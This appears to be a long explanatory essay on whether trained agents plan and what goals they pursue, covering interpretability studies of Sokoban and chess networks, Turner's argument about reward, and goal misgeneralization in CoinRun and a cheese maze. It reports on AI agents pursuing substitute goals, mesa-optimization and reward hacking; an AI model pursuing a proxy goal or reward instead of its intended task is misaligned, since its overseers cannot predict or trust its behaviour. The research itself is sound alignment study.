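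| Kind of patient | Healthy blood pressure in training? | In training, both models | With second drug, first model | With second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | No | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | No | A | B | A |
| 4 | Yes | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | No | Neither | B | A |
| Share who recover | | A 0.4, B 0.6 | A 0.2, B 0.8 | A 0.8, B 0.4 |

In training, a system with either model prefers B, and both models make the same predictions about blood pressure and recovery. With the second drug, a system with the first model still chooses B, while one with the second model switches to A. An observer can't tell from the training data which model the system has.

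The two models disagree only about kinds 2, 3 and 5, because training never showed what happens when these patients have healthy blood pressure. Among patients who already had healthy blood pressure in training, B worked for everyone and A for only half. That doesn't make B a safe prediction for kinds 2, 3 and 5, since they may differ from those patients in other ways that affect how they respond.

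Past behaviour does narrow the possibilities. Kind 1 recovers only with B and kind 4 recovers with either treatment, so if only B worked for the other three kinds, B would lead by 4/5 = 0.8. If only A worked for them, A would lead by 3/5 − 1/5 = 0.4. Bellot and colleagues calculate these limits. The observer can rule out a lead of 0.5 for A, but can't tell which treatment the system would choose.

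The limits are tighter if the new condition was already common in training. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients had healthy blood pressure, and B cured 30 more of those 90 than A did. The other 10 patients could reduce B's lead by at most 10, so B would still lead by at least 20 and the observer could predict the choice. If the observer and the system know that something about blood pressure will change but not what, past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

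Uncertainty about the goal makes a system's choice even harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that pursues its own internal measure of health. Suppose that when the recorded measure indicates health, the internal one agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. A could then lead by up to 0.64 instead of 0.4, and B by up to 0.82 instead of 0.8. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures are related, they again can't learn anything about the system's choice from its past behaviour.

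None of this contradicts the world-model theorems. The two medical models predict the same results for each treatment in training, so an analyst who recovered those results exactly still couldn't rule out either model. Richens and colleagues point out that succeeding at new goals in one environment requires strictly less knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about such changes. In almost all worlds that meet its assumptions, an analyst can identify the causal structure from optimal policies for changed environments. For the medical system, one choice with the second drug would rule out one of the two models in the table, although other models might still fit.

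### A table that copies a planner

Suppose an engineer runs a planner on every situation it could meet within some time limit, including every goal and every history of observations, and records its choices in a table. The engineer then builds an agent that only looks up choices in that table. The planner's predictions influenced what went into the table, but the new agent makes no predictions when it acts.

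A behavioural test cannot distinguish the planner from the table if the table covers every situation in the test. If the recorded histories include rounds where pellets became worthless or the passages were swapped, the table passes those tests on the first press. Richens and colleagues' procedure would also extract the same world model from both agents, because it uses only the policy. Asking the agents to explain themselves wouldn't help either if the engineer had recorded the planner's answers.

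The engineer could record the planner's delays along with its choices and have the table reproduce both. Timing would then not distinguish the two, even though a planner can take longer over a long route and a table normally takes about the same time over every entry. On Butlin's account the copy has no goals, but nobody could discover this from its behaviour.

The best behavioural test is a situation that the agent's engineer did not provide for, and in practice there are many that an engineer cannot provide for. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* accepts that an infinite lookup table could in principle imitate an agent perfectly, but argues that limits such as memory rule this out in practice.

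Suppose a small building has 30 doors, each of which can be open or shut. There are 2³⁰ possible arrangements, more than a billion, and a complete table needs entries for every one. A planner needs only a map and one stored fact about each door. Adding another door gives the planner one more fact to store but doubles the number of arrangements the table must cover.

A tester can therefore draw an arrangement at random after the engineer has finished. A table covering a million arrangements would include the new one less than once in a thousand draws. If an agent with limited memory finds its way through most randomly drawn arrangements, it can't be relying on a stored answer for each.

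That doesn't make it a planner. A simple rule like the one *Portia* spiders follow, such as taking the open door closest to the direction of the goal, might work in most buildings without predicting anything. The tester can look for layouts that defeat a particular rule, such as one where that door leads to a dead end. But each such test excludes only the rules the tester has thought of, and an agent that fails it might still be a planner that looks only a few steps ahead.

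Changing the agents' internal states is a more direct test. If an experimenter alters the planner's record of where one door leads, the planner's choices change for every starting point and goal whose best route depends on that record. Altering one entry in the table changes only one choice, so the experimenter would have to find and rewrite every entry that depends on that door to produce the same pattern. Researchers have used similar interventions on networks that appear to plan.

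## Do agents trained without a model of the world learn to plan?

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a model-free network to play Sokoban with an actor–critic method, but it still played as if it were planning.

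### Extra time to compute

The network keeps a list of numbers for each square of the board. It updates each list by convolution, which combines the lists for that square and its neighbours using the same weights everywhere on the board. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers of this kind run three times before each move, each run being called a tick, and the numbers carry over to the next move.

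After a billion training steps, this network solved 99 per cent of levels it had not been trained on. Three networks designed with the structure of a planning algorithm solved between 56 and 84 per cent.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time. Their network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. After training on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 per cent worse on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 per cent for a smaller version. To give the network more time, they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve with the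 extra time.

These results are consistent with planning but don't establish it. A convolution mostly carries information between neighbouring squares, so any calculation that depends on a distant part of the board takes several updates. Extra time would therefore help a network apply a rule such as "don't push a box into a passage if another box is at the far end", even though the rule involves no sequence of future actions. Guez and colleagues asked what to make of a network that copies a planner almost perfectly, and they chose not to tie their definition of planning to the agent's inner workings.

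### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts differently because of them. Under this definition, the agent doesn't need a separate model of its environment, as long as it predicts consequences somehow.

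The three conditions require different evidence. A network could forecast its own moves without the forecast affecting what it does, which would meet the first condition but not the third. It could also choose one route and follow it without checking whether the route works.

### Reading future moves with probes

Bush and colleagues guessed that a Sokoban planner would track, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

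They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read these values from the network. The simplest probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer keeps for one square. For each of the five values, it multiplies these numbers by a separate set of weights and adds the results, then picks the value with the largest total. It has only 160 weights (32 × 5), so it cannot do much calculation of its own. The correct answers came from what the agent went on to do, so a probe's score measured how well it predicted the agent's later behavior.

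Bush and colleagues scored the probes with F1 because accuracy would be misleading. The agent never steps onto about four squares in five, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. For each value, F1 combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. The table shows the average of their F1 scores over the five values, so "never" counts no more than "left". A perfect probe would score 1.

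| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input for one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw input for a 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Network's numbers for one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Network's numbers for a 3 × 3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

(The ranges cover the network's three layers.)

The raw input for one square shows little more than whether it holds a wall, a box or a target. A probe can use the network's numbers for the same square to predict most of what will happen there, so the network must have gathered information from elsewhere on the board. This comparison makes it unlikely that the probe is computing the forecast itself. Widening the probe to nine squares improves its predictions much more when it reads the raw input than when it reads the network's numbers, which suggests that the network stores the forecast for each square at that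 square.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read the information from the network, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, Richens and colleagues extract world models from agents' behaviour, but this doesn't show that the agents use those models.

### Plans that change before the agent moves

Bush and colleagues read the network's forecast for every square at once and drew it as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and they changed from tick to tick.

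In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor, the shortest route to a target. Pushing it that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced the short one. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, but one of the boxes could not reach any other target. The arrows for the other box then switched to a different target.

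These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they don't show how often, because Bush and colleagues selected the examples and built the levels by hand. The researchers also altered levels partway through. In the examples they show, the network formed a new route when a new wall blocked the planned one. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network sometimes kept its old plan. The researchers suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

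In a larger experiment on 1,000 levels, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The arrows predicted the agent's later behaviour increasingly well as the ticks passed, so the network was using the time to improve its forecast.

They also built levels where the obvious first push sends a box onto a nearby target but seals off a corridor with another box and target at its end. If the network searches backward from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without extra steps, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with the longest. The rule about passages described earlier would produce the same delay, because information still has to travel along the corridor. The arrows are better evidence, because they extended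 step by step from the far end of the corridor, and the first push changed once they reached the entrance.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) cites a related finding from earlier work on the same kind of network. The network often pauses for a few steps before acting, even when nobody makes it wait, and its plan changes faster during those pauses. The pauses resemble those of the rat that stops at a fork, except that the researchers could read the network's plan as it changed.

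### Changing the plan

Researchers can test whether the forecast affects behaviour by changing the network's activations to alter it. A probe has 32 weights for "never", and the network has 32 activations for each square. Adding each weight to the corresponding activation raises the probe's score for "never" on that square. If the network uses the information that the probe detects, the agent should then avoid the square.

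Bush and colleagues tried this on 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and on another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotation and reflection. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random lists of similar size.

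| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, using the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probes' lists clearly worked better than random ones. Random lists still did surprisingly well, though their results for the agent's path varied greatly between lists, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. The agent has only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one may send it along the long one. When the researchers left out the "never" part and added only the direction, the changes worked less well, especially for the agent's path. Some of the success on those levels may therefore come from blocking squares rather than from giving the network a new plan.

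Another experiment avoids this problem, because the agent had to do something it normally failed to do. Bush and colleagues made 200 more levels, each with a corridor that the obvious first push would seal off. The agent solved most of these levels when given extra time, but none without it. The researchers then marked the corridor's entrance as a square that the agent would step onto on its way in. When they made this change in the second layer, the agent often pushed the box aside and solved the level without extra time. Changing only the agent's path therefore also changed what it did with a box. A planner should respond this way, because one part of a plan constrains the others.

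The forecasts and the benefit from extra time also developed together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. When the probes read a copy's future moves more accurately, that copy also gained more from five extra steps on 1,000 medium levels. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, since many abilities improve during early training.

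### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network and found its main parts in four others that they trained separately. They could read the plan directly from individual channels, without probes. Each layer keeps a list of numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one position in that list, so its values across all the squares form a map of the board. The network has three layers with 32 channels each, or 96 in total.

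The researchers inspected each channel and identified 59 "path channels". A high value at a square in a box channel labelled "right", for example, means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed.

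Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels by 41.3 per cent. The path channels therefore matter more than the others, even when the same number of each is erased.

The network builds its paths with kernels, small grids of weights that determine how the values at one square affect those nearby. Some kernels mark the first moves beside boxes and targets. Others extend a path forward from a box or backward from a target.

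Suppose a box stands in square 2 of a long row and its target is square 10. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 2 to 9. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the network first marks "right" at squares 2 and 9. If each update extends the marks inward by one square from each end, they cover squares 2, 3, 8 and 9 after one update, and all eight squares after three. Working forward from the box alone would take seven updates.

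If square 6 contains a wall, the network gives that square a negative value in the "right" channel. The kernel that extends paths backward from targets also carries this negative value back through squares 5, 4 and 3, where it cancels the marks. Another route can then replace this one. The network has kernels for turning, but they are weaker than the ones that continue straight ahead, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

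When two routes for a box remain, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, and both routes stayed active.

The kernels contain part of a world model, because the one for "right" marks the square that a push to the right leads to. They also explain how the network can reject a bad route. The network removes routes that obstacles block, then keeps the one with the strongest signal. When two routes are equally good, a fixed bias in the weights can decide between them. This evaluation is more limited than R-Max's, which adds up the predicted reward for every sequence.

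Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the channels control the agent's moves. Changing box channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for probes. For the agent's own path, changing the channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases and using probes in 20.7 per cent. They explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe-based intervention may therefore have a weak effect because the probe picked out the wrong channels, even if the network does use a plan.

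They also used their account of the kernels to improve the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Making the path-extending kernels 1.4 times as strong enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a network with an explicit search through possible moves, but they examined the network alone as it chose a move from a single position. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't.

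The researchers used activation patching, which needs no probe. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the best move was different, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, the original activations for that square held information it needed.

The network's choice of move depended unusually heavily on the square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activations at that square in a middle layer with those from an altered version of the puzzle had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 per cent. Doing the same to even the most important square unrelated to the current move, this future move or the alteration had a much smaller effect on average. The researchers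 also found a connection that carries information from the future landing square back to the square of the immediate move. Removing it substantially reduced the network's preference for the right move in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the future landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

This is weaker evidence about trial-and-error learning than the Sokoban studies provide, because the chess network learned to match the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. An explicit planner therefore supplied its training examples. Jenner and colleagues also tested only whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, not whether it compares several. Their results show that a network can learn to use a predicted future move when choosing its current one.

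Even then, the prediction may not decide the final move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. They collected 8,648 such cases and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. They also tested additional look-ahead connections that Cruz had identified in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). The network still represented the winning continuation, and this representation still raised the probability of the right first move, but not by enough to make it the final output.

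Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers favour safe play. When they altered the activations in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. The training procedure does not explain the errors, because it would have put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the right move in these positions.

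An agent can therefore form a good plan and then act against it, much as a strong habit outweighed a correct prediction in the two-lever example. This means that failing a behavioural test doesn't establish that an agent can't plan. Finding a planning mechanism also isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

### How far the evidence reaches

The Sokoban studies are strong evidence that model-free training can produce planning. Probes found the plan, interventions that changed the plan also changed the agent's behaviour, and the kernels explain how the plan forms. The claim that the agent evaluates plans has the weakest evidence, though the pruning mechanism supports it.

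However, the evidence covers a narrow range of agents. Bush and colleagues also report evidence from a different type of network in Sokoban and from the original type in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Planning is especially useful in Sokoban because mistakes are often permanent, and the levels vary too much for an agent to memorise the solutions. Training is less likely to produce a planner when a task has few situations or its mistakes are easy to correct.

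The networks' layout also suits the puzzle. They keep separate activations for each square and pass information between neighbouring squares, so a path on the board can be represented as a path through the activations. Leela also keeps separate activations for each square of the chessboard. In an agent without such a layout, a plan might be spread across many activations and be much harder to find.

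Researchers also have to decide what to look for. Bush and colleagues chose their two kinds of forecast because they seemed useful for planning in Sokoban. If their probes had failed, the network might still have been planning with other concepts. Taufeeque and colleagues partly avoided this problem by inspecting every channel, but they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96. Deciding what to probe for is harder with language models, because their possible actions don't lie on a grid.

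### Does the plan contain a goal?

To build a path backward from a target, an agent needs some record of where the target is. Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mostly mark the positions of targets, though some also mark boxes or the agent. These marks might represent only what is visible on the board, as the bird's visual state in Dretske's account represents pellets already in front of it.

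The way the network uses targets is good evidence that it represents a goal, at least for individual boxes and targets. Signals from a target start a path that ends there and stop the path from running past it. The finished path then leads the agent to push a box onto that square. The signals therefore help select actions based on a condition that doesn't yet hold, which is that a box is on the target.

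Bush and colleagues reach a similar view after testing the network on levels unlike those in training. The network still connected boxes to targets when there were five or six of each, and even when the board had no agent to move the boxes. They conclude that the goal of the search is to connect boxes to targets. In some levels without an agent, though, the plan disappeared after many steps, and they could not explain why.

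The overall objective of solving the level is harder to locate in the network. The tendency to connect every box to a target comes from the kernels, whose weights are the same in every level. The network might therefore solve the level by completing one path after another, without any state that represents "all boxes on targets".

The goal that guides the paths also differs from the training objective. Training favours short solutions by subtracting a little reward for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels don't reflect a path's length. The agent still usually takes short paths because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal search, and they consider the mismatch harmless in this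 case.

A more direct test would be to move the mark by lowering the target channels at the real target and raising them at an empty square. If the mark works as a goal, the path should end at the empty square and the agent should push a box there. Researchers have tried a similar change in a network that solves mazes.

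## Do trained agents represent the reward or something that went with it?

The marks that guide the Sokoban network's paths represent targets, not the reward the agent earned by covering them. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that we should expect this. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he claims that reward changes a policy during training, but that nothing in this process requires the policy to represent reward.

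Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward explicitly. In 2023 he added that his essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in response to reward.

### How reward changes a policy

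Suppose an agent can step left or right, and its policy has a single adjustable weight w. It steps right with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). After a step right, REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, changes the weight as follows:

w ← w + α × r × (1 − p)

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate. If w starts at 0, p starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, a reward of 1 for a step right raises w to 0.5 and p to 0.62, and a second raises them to 0.88 and 0.71. A reward of 0 changes neither. The reward only sets the size of each change. The finished policy consists of w and the formula for p, and it doesn't take r as an input.

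Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and grasping it. Turner sees no reason why the robot would press the button if it later learned what the button does, because training never strengthened any calculation aimed at the button. He adds that a robot whose goal is to put trash away would avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to do something else.

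Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce animals that pursue fitness as such.

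Convergence proofs like Watkins and Dayan's guarantee a policy that earns as much reward as possible only if the agent tries every action in every state. Turner points out that an agent in the real world would soon destroy itself that way, so the proofs support the objection less than they seem to.

The update rule supports Turner's weaker claim, that a policy can earn reward without representing it. His stronger claim, that reward is unlikely to become an agent's main goal, depends on what the network computes early in training. If an agent already chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded, training will strengthen that tendency too. Turner expects calculations about the task to develop before this tendency does.

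### Agents that search for reward

Some agents do predict reward and use those predictions to choose actions. A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion of Turner's claim, gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo searches through possible moves and scores positions partly with a learned estimate of its chance of winning and partly by simulating games to the end, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. MuZero, a later program, learns a model that predicts rewards and uses it to search for actions with a high predicted total.

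These programs fall outside the methods Turner was discussing. They represent predicted reward and use it to select actions, but that doesn't make them reward optimizers in his sense. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, and if someone disconnected the reward signal after training, it would still choose moves that it predicted would lead to a win, because its simulations apply the rules of Go.

Another reply in the discussion is that model-free training can itself produce an agent that adapts to reward. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network with no input learns to press the left lever. If training stops and the rewards are swapped, it keeps pressing left. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, and has trained through many such swaps, can change levers after a few failures, even with its weights fixed. The reply is a thought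 experiment, but Wang and colleagues' network for the two-step task did adapt to reward in this way.

Such a network is sensitive to reward, but reward may not be its goal. The same reply describes a short rule that could replace the network. The rule repeats the last choice if past rewards add up to enough, and otherwise switches. It uses reward as evidence about which lever to press, but does not represent reward as something to obtain.

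Representing reward is more useful to a policy when it trains on many tasks that share little except a score. Turner accepts that training on both mazes and sonnets might strengthen thoughts about reward in every task, but strengthen each task's specific skills only in that task. Since language models learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, he also withdraws his earlier argument, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, that thoughts about reward would arise too late to become a main goal. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them spontaneously.

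### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what an agent pursues when its reward always comes with something else. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the run and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

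They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still handled the hazards well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Collecting most of the coins is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing them, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it along the way. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it, so the difference could be because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

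Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall by letting it pass through. It kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Unlike the policy, the critic (the value estimator used to train it) had learned to respond to the end of the level. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher there than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the wall, its estimate peaked just before the agent passed through.

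This result helps interpret the missed coins. An agent that pursued reward but wrongly expected it at the end of the level would also run past the coin. But if the agent had been pursuing the reward its critic predicted, it should have stopped at the wall or turned back. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic predicted more reward at a particular place.

A simple change in training can prevent this failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure, then spread the training coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, which produced an agent that could find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly.

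### Why training behaviour cannot settle the question

When the coin is always at the end, running right and seeking the coin produce the same actions and the same rewards. The reward therefore doesn't favour learning one over the other, and someone watching the agent on those levels can't tell which it learned, because behaviour often fits more than one reward function. Which one the network learns depends on what its design and training method make easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents often learn a substitute goal because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

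Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define when a level can reveal the difference between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a substitute. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the substitute is also best for the intended goal, so training on it never discourages an agent from pursuing the substitute as well as possible. A level is "distinguishing" if at least one of the best policies for the substitute is not best for the intended goal.

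A few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose the highest possible reward in each level is 1, and training stops when the agent's average is within 0.01 of the best achievable. If only 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing, an agent that fails all of them loses at most 0.01, so training can still end with such an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that this can happen. In CoinRun, when 2 per cent of levels had randomly placed coins, an agent that ignored the coins and missed 41 per cent of them would lose only 0.02 × 0.41 = 0.008 of the available reward. Yet that small difference was apparently enough to change what the agents learned.

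Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If an agent ignores the coin, this method selects levels where the coin is away from the end. They prove that an agent trained nearly perfectly this way can't do much worse than the best policy on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this type worked better than training on randomly chosen levels, although some agents still pursued the substitute.

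Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level but not from the reward, because the coin still gives the reward. To separate the coin from the reward, the experimenter also has to move the coin while leaving the reward at the end of the level.

| Change after training | Agent that moves right | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that seeks reward and knows where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
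| Coin and reward both move | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Coin moves, reward stays | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end |

The last column requires the agent to have a way to learn where the reward is. The original CoinRun agents had none, because their policies received only images. With training switched off, moving the reward without changing the images could not have changed what they did.

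### A tendency, an object or a condition

An agent that reliably reaches its goal in training may have learned any of three things. It may have a fixed tendency, such as running right, that doesn't depend on where anything is. It may track an object and approach it wherever it goes. Or it may pursue a condition, and would use new means to bring it about if the usual ones stopped working. A moth tracks a lamp in the second way, following it when someone carries it around a garden. But if the lamp is behind a closed window, the moth keeps hitting the glass instead of flying in through an open door, as it might if it pursued the condition of being near the lamp.

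The CoinRun policy is a good example of a fixed tendency, but another of Langosco and colleagues' agents seems to have learned to track objects. It was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. It was evidently responding to the appearance of keys, whether or not they could help it open a chest.

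The Sokoban network comes closer to pursuing a condition, namely that the box is on a target. When researchers blocked its planned route with a new wall, it found another way to get the box to a target. This behavior is more flexible than approaching a visible object, though the network still used the same kind of action, pushing.

The term "goal misgeneralization" covers all three cases. Langosco and colleagues apply it when an agent in a new environment gets little reward but acts capably, as if pursuing a different reward. To judge whether a policy is an agent, they ask whether its path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following fixed responses to what it observes. On paths they generated in a 20 × 20 grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, but only 0.0674 for one that moved randomly until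 it met a familiar route. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues left "low reward" undefined. More importantly, their definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent can have a misgeneralized goal without representing any goal.

### Cheese in the maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network inside one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. The network had been trained on mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 region. In tests where the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

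Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. They used three distances to predict its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for walking distance. A planner comparing routes should care about walking distance, so this suggests that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the approach. They found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen other networks, which had trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes.

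Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network had activations that marked the position of the cheese. They replaced these activations with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the point of choice in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent's choices mainly through the position of the cheese, but also through some other information they carry.

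Mini and colleagues then moved the mark by setting a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value at a position they chose. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and the agent sometimes ignored the mark, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

They measured the effect by the average probability, per step, that the agent would take the direct route to the marked square. In small mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At an average of 0.647, the agent would still have only a 0.013 probability (0.647¹⁰) of following a ten-step route without a wrong turn or a pause. Placing cheese on the square worked better than either change, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in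 other ways.

These interventions show that the network tracks an object and uses its location to choose actions. They are weaker evidence that it represents reaching the cheese as a condition to bring about, because moving the mark changes where the cheese appears to be without changing what the agent seeks. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the difference that the cheese made to the network's activations, then subtracted it as the agent ran. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding the difference instead had no effect. If the activations measured how strongly the agent was seeking cheese, adding more should have made it more likely to turn that way. Subtracting the difference often had the same effect as stopping the network from seeing the cheese.

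The network's tendency to approach cheese could lie in the weights that read these channels. It finds its way through unfamiliar mazes, so it isn't repeating a memorised route, but it had practised navigating mazes extensively in training. A better test of whether it pursues a condition would offer a new means of reaching the cheese, such as a switch that opens a shortcut. The agent would first need to learn, in a maze without cheese, what the switch does, so that training could not reward it for using the switch to reach cheese.

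### Trying to replace a goal

If an agent keeps its current goal in one place and uses general skills to pursue it, an experimenter should be able to replace the goal without changing the skills. In a preliminary investigation, researchers tried this on a model-free agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The game rewards many achievements, some of which depend on others. For example, the player needs wood to make a crafting table, and a crafting table to make a pickaxe. The agent was a network with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

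The researcher first trained probes to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather or which achievement it would complete. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game's description of the scene, because the situation often made the next sensible action obvious. The probes' accuracy was therefore no evidence that the network stored a goal separately. Using the probes to change the network's activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

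Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows or making torches, and then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the copy at the new task. When the researcher transferred the weights for two tasks, the agent usually pursued both.

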